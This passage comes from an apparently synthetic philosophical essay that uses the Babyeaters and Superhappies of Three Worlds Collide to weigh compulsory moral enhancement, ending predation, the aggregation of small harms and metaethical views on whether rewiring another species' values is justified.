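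That is a good reply, but it is limited because nobody forced the kind person to be kind. Harris's argument has a different weakness. Other people are harmed when someone uses the freedom to fall, as when Babyeater parents eat someone who is begging them not to.

Compulsory enhancement is also hard to defend as protection for third parties. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus. To stop those eight thousand people, a government would have to treat all eight billion, nearly all of whom threaten nobody and so aren't liable to forced treatment. The government would have to defend the treatment as it might defend compulsory vaccination, by showing that each person loses very little. The Babyeaters' rescuers don't have this problem, because almost every adult Babyeater kills.

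Savulescu and Persson also imagined a milder method, the *God Machine*, which reads everyone's mind and intervenes only when somebody is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. It then makes the would-be murderer change his mind. The machine would save the Babyeater children and leave the adults' other desires unchanged, but whoever controlled it would have enormous power over everyone else.

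Parker Crutchfield argues in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019) that a government should run any compulsory moral bioenhancement programme in secret. Secrecy would make it very hard for people to correct a government that was wrong about morality, such as a Babyeater government that used the same powers to make parents less merciful.

### Lions that don't hunt

Predators also harm animals that don't want to be eaten. In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), McMahan argued that if people could end predation without doing more harm than they prevented, they would have a reason to do it. They might let carnivorous species die out gradually or alter the animals' genes so that later generations ate plants. He accepted that nobody yet knows enough about ecology to try.

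The British philosopher David Pearce hopes that biotechnology will eventually abolish suffering in all sentient life. *Reprogramming Predators*, BLTC's short introduction to his proposal, imagines that we discover aliens whose lives vary only in how blissful they are. They eat cultured meat, and the animals in their wildlife parks live together peacefully while contraceptive vaccines limit their population. *Reprogramming Predators* asks whether we should urge the park guardians to bring back hunting and disembowelling.

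Few of us would turn herbivores into predators. Like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, this example challenges the view that predation is good in itself. It gives weaker support for altering existing predators, because someone who objects to remaking existing animals can refuse both to turn herbivores into predators and to turn predators into herbivores.

The most obvious practical objection is that without predators, herds may grow until they starve. Contraception could prevent this, but people would then have to manage every forest and sea indefinitely. Others object that something valuable is lost when wild animals live in what amounts to a well-run park. That may be true, but it is reasonable to ask why gazelles should suffer to preserve it.

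A lion is much less responsible for its killing than an adult Babyeater is, because it can't consider the gazelle's point of view and would starve without meat. If liability requires responsibility, as McMahan thinks, lions aren't liable to anything. Yet altering a lion may wrong it less than altering a Babyeater would, because the lion has less to lose by being changed. It presumably has no commitment to hunting that outlasts its wish to hunt, and a genetic change made before birth wouldn't override any desire.

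### The child with the broken finger

The Superhappies can use the defence argument against humans, whose children never agreed to feel pain either. The Lady 3rd says that when a child anywhere calls for its pain to stop, her people will answer, even if it takes 65,536 ships. Akon later wonders why doctors in his society only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger while the child screams, and can't find a good answer.

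The obvious difference is severity, since a broken finger heals and a Babyeater child is digested for a month before dying. But small pains can add up. Suppose humanity has ten billion children and one in a hundred breaks a finger each year. If one death in a Babyeater's stomach is as bad as a million broken fingers, those hundred million broken fingers are as bad as a hundred such deaths, and the crew would probably have wanted to act if they had heard of that many.

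To avoid this result, someone has to deny that small harms add up in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man called Jones who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station must interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it should, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. If we compare individuals one at a time, a Babyeater child loses more by being eaten than its parent loses by being rewired. But a human child with a broken finger loses less than an adult who is made to give up values she would rather die than lose.

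Severity in this sense is a plausible reason to treat the two species differently, but it doesn't protect every human practice. A child in agony from an untreated burn would have a much better claim to Superhappy help.

The victims' own wishes separate the two cases less clearly, because both groups of children want their pain to stop. But most human children grow up and can say whether they mind having been able to feel pain. Only about one Babyeater child in a hundred survives. The survivors approve, but by then they have acquired the adult instincts, and the children who died can't give their opinion.

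The children's wishes also limit what anyone may do on their behalf. A child with a broken finger wants the pain to stop. She isn't asking for her parents to lose their capacity for grief, or for her society to start eating infants. If the Superhappies sent better anaesthetics and insisted that doctors use them on children, the defence argument would support them, and humans might have no good reason to refuse. But the argument gives the Superhappies no right to alter an adult who wants to keep her own pain and makes nobody else suffer for it, since they can alter their own empathy if her pain hurts them.

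The wishes of the supposed victims also count against a crusade by the Babyeaters. Some Babyeater science fiction portrays aliens who spare their children as monsters to be exterminated, but the spared children want to stay alive.

### Whose "should"?

Many people would explain the difference more simply by saying that the Babyeaters are wrong about morality and humans are right. Whether this is a good explanation depends on *metaethics*, the study of what moral judgments are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Yudkowsky wrote the novella partly to illustrate his own views on the subject.

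Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes. If one of those truths is that no being should eat a begging child, the Babyeaters are mistaken, and changing their desire might count as a correction. In a comment quoted in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a Less Wrong discussion that Yudkowsky joined, Toby Ord cites a survey of philosophers in which 56.3 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7 per cent towards anti-realism.

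The same discussion distinguishes ordinary realism from *strong moral realism*, the claim that almost all beings would agree on how the universe ought to be if they had enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world. If that were true, the rescuers could teach the Babyeaters science instead of re-engineering their values. In the novella, however, three species have mastered interstellar travel and still disagree about pain and children. An ordinary realist can accept this disagreement because she thinks moral truth applies to the Babyeaters whether or not any argument could persuade them.

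Yudkowsky thinks the two species are discussing different subjects. In *The Meaning of Right*, he approaches morality by asking how a certain procedure in the brain feels from the inside. On his view, "right" refers to a particular set of concerns, such as whether people live and enjoy themselves, and humans are built to find those concerns compelling. The Babyeater word refers to something else, so the translation program is wrong to render it as "good". With a better translation, both species would agree that the Babyeater word applies to eating children and that eating children isn't right. They would still fight over the children, because they care about different things.

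The Confessor similarly tells Akon that the Babyeaters do the "baby-eating thing to do" and the Superhappies do the "Super Happy thing to do", and that neither is evidence about what is right. Humans who rewired the Babyeaters would therefore be acting on human values, not correcting a mistake in the Babyeaters' reasoning.

In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky argues against a morality completely outside human concerns. He asks how a morality that humans can't perceive, and could never be given any argument for adopting, would differ from a stone tablet inscribed "Thou shalt murder" with no justification. This is a good objection to a morality that nobody could have any reason to care about, but most realists don't believe in one. They think a child's agony is itself a reason to stop, even for a Babyeater who will never see it that way.

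Realists can also object that Yudkowsky treats real moral disagreements as differences in what words mean. A commenter in the Less Wrong discussion replaces the Babyeaters with Spaniards. If Spaniards put family duty ahead of freedom, we could say that their word *ética* doesn't mean "ethics" and that we never disagreed with them. That would be absurd, since we translate the word as "ethics" and then argue. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar point in 1991 with Moral Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" to guide their actions as we do, but apply the words according to a different moral theory. Most people feel that we would disagree with them about what is right, not that we would be talking about different things.

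Yudkowsky can answer that Spaniards share most human concerns and could be persuaded, whereas the Babyeaters couldn't. That difference is real, but it affects whether the argument can be settled, and people can disagree about things they can't settle.

Relativists object that Yudkowsky's view is itself a form of relativism, because he picked out the human concerns from countless possible ones and called them "right". A relativist would say that humans should act on human preferences instead of the Babyeaters' because those are the preferences humans have. One commenter admits that people find this answer unpalatable, partly because it seems to let human cultures force their preferences on one another too.

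Yudkowsky rejects that answer. His own answer is that "children shouldn't die, they should live and be happy and have fun", which doesn't mention humans. He thinks eating babies would still be wrong if somebody altered all humans to enjoy it.

On Yudkowsky's view, an engineer can't justify changing a species' values by making its members want the result. If what is right for a species were whatever its members currently want, the Superhappies could make it right for humans to eat infants by making humans want to. The people who live happily ever after in the "Normal Ending" may approve of what they have become, but their approval doesn't change what "right" meant when Akon used the word.

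Moral realism doesn't justify force by itself either. If the three species hold incompatible views about the same question, at most one of them can be completely right. Under a rule that anyone sure of the moral truth may rewire everyone else, all three would try to rewire the others, and at least two would be acting on mistaken views. A rule that people may stop what the victims are trying to escape, using the mildest means that work, is much less dangerous when the person following it is wrong. The Babyeaters would reject that rule too. A realist would say that they are mistaken, and Yudkowsky would say that they are answering a different question, but either could support a rescue that takes the children to safety and leaves the adults' minds alone.
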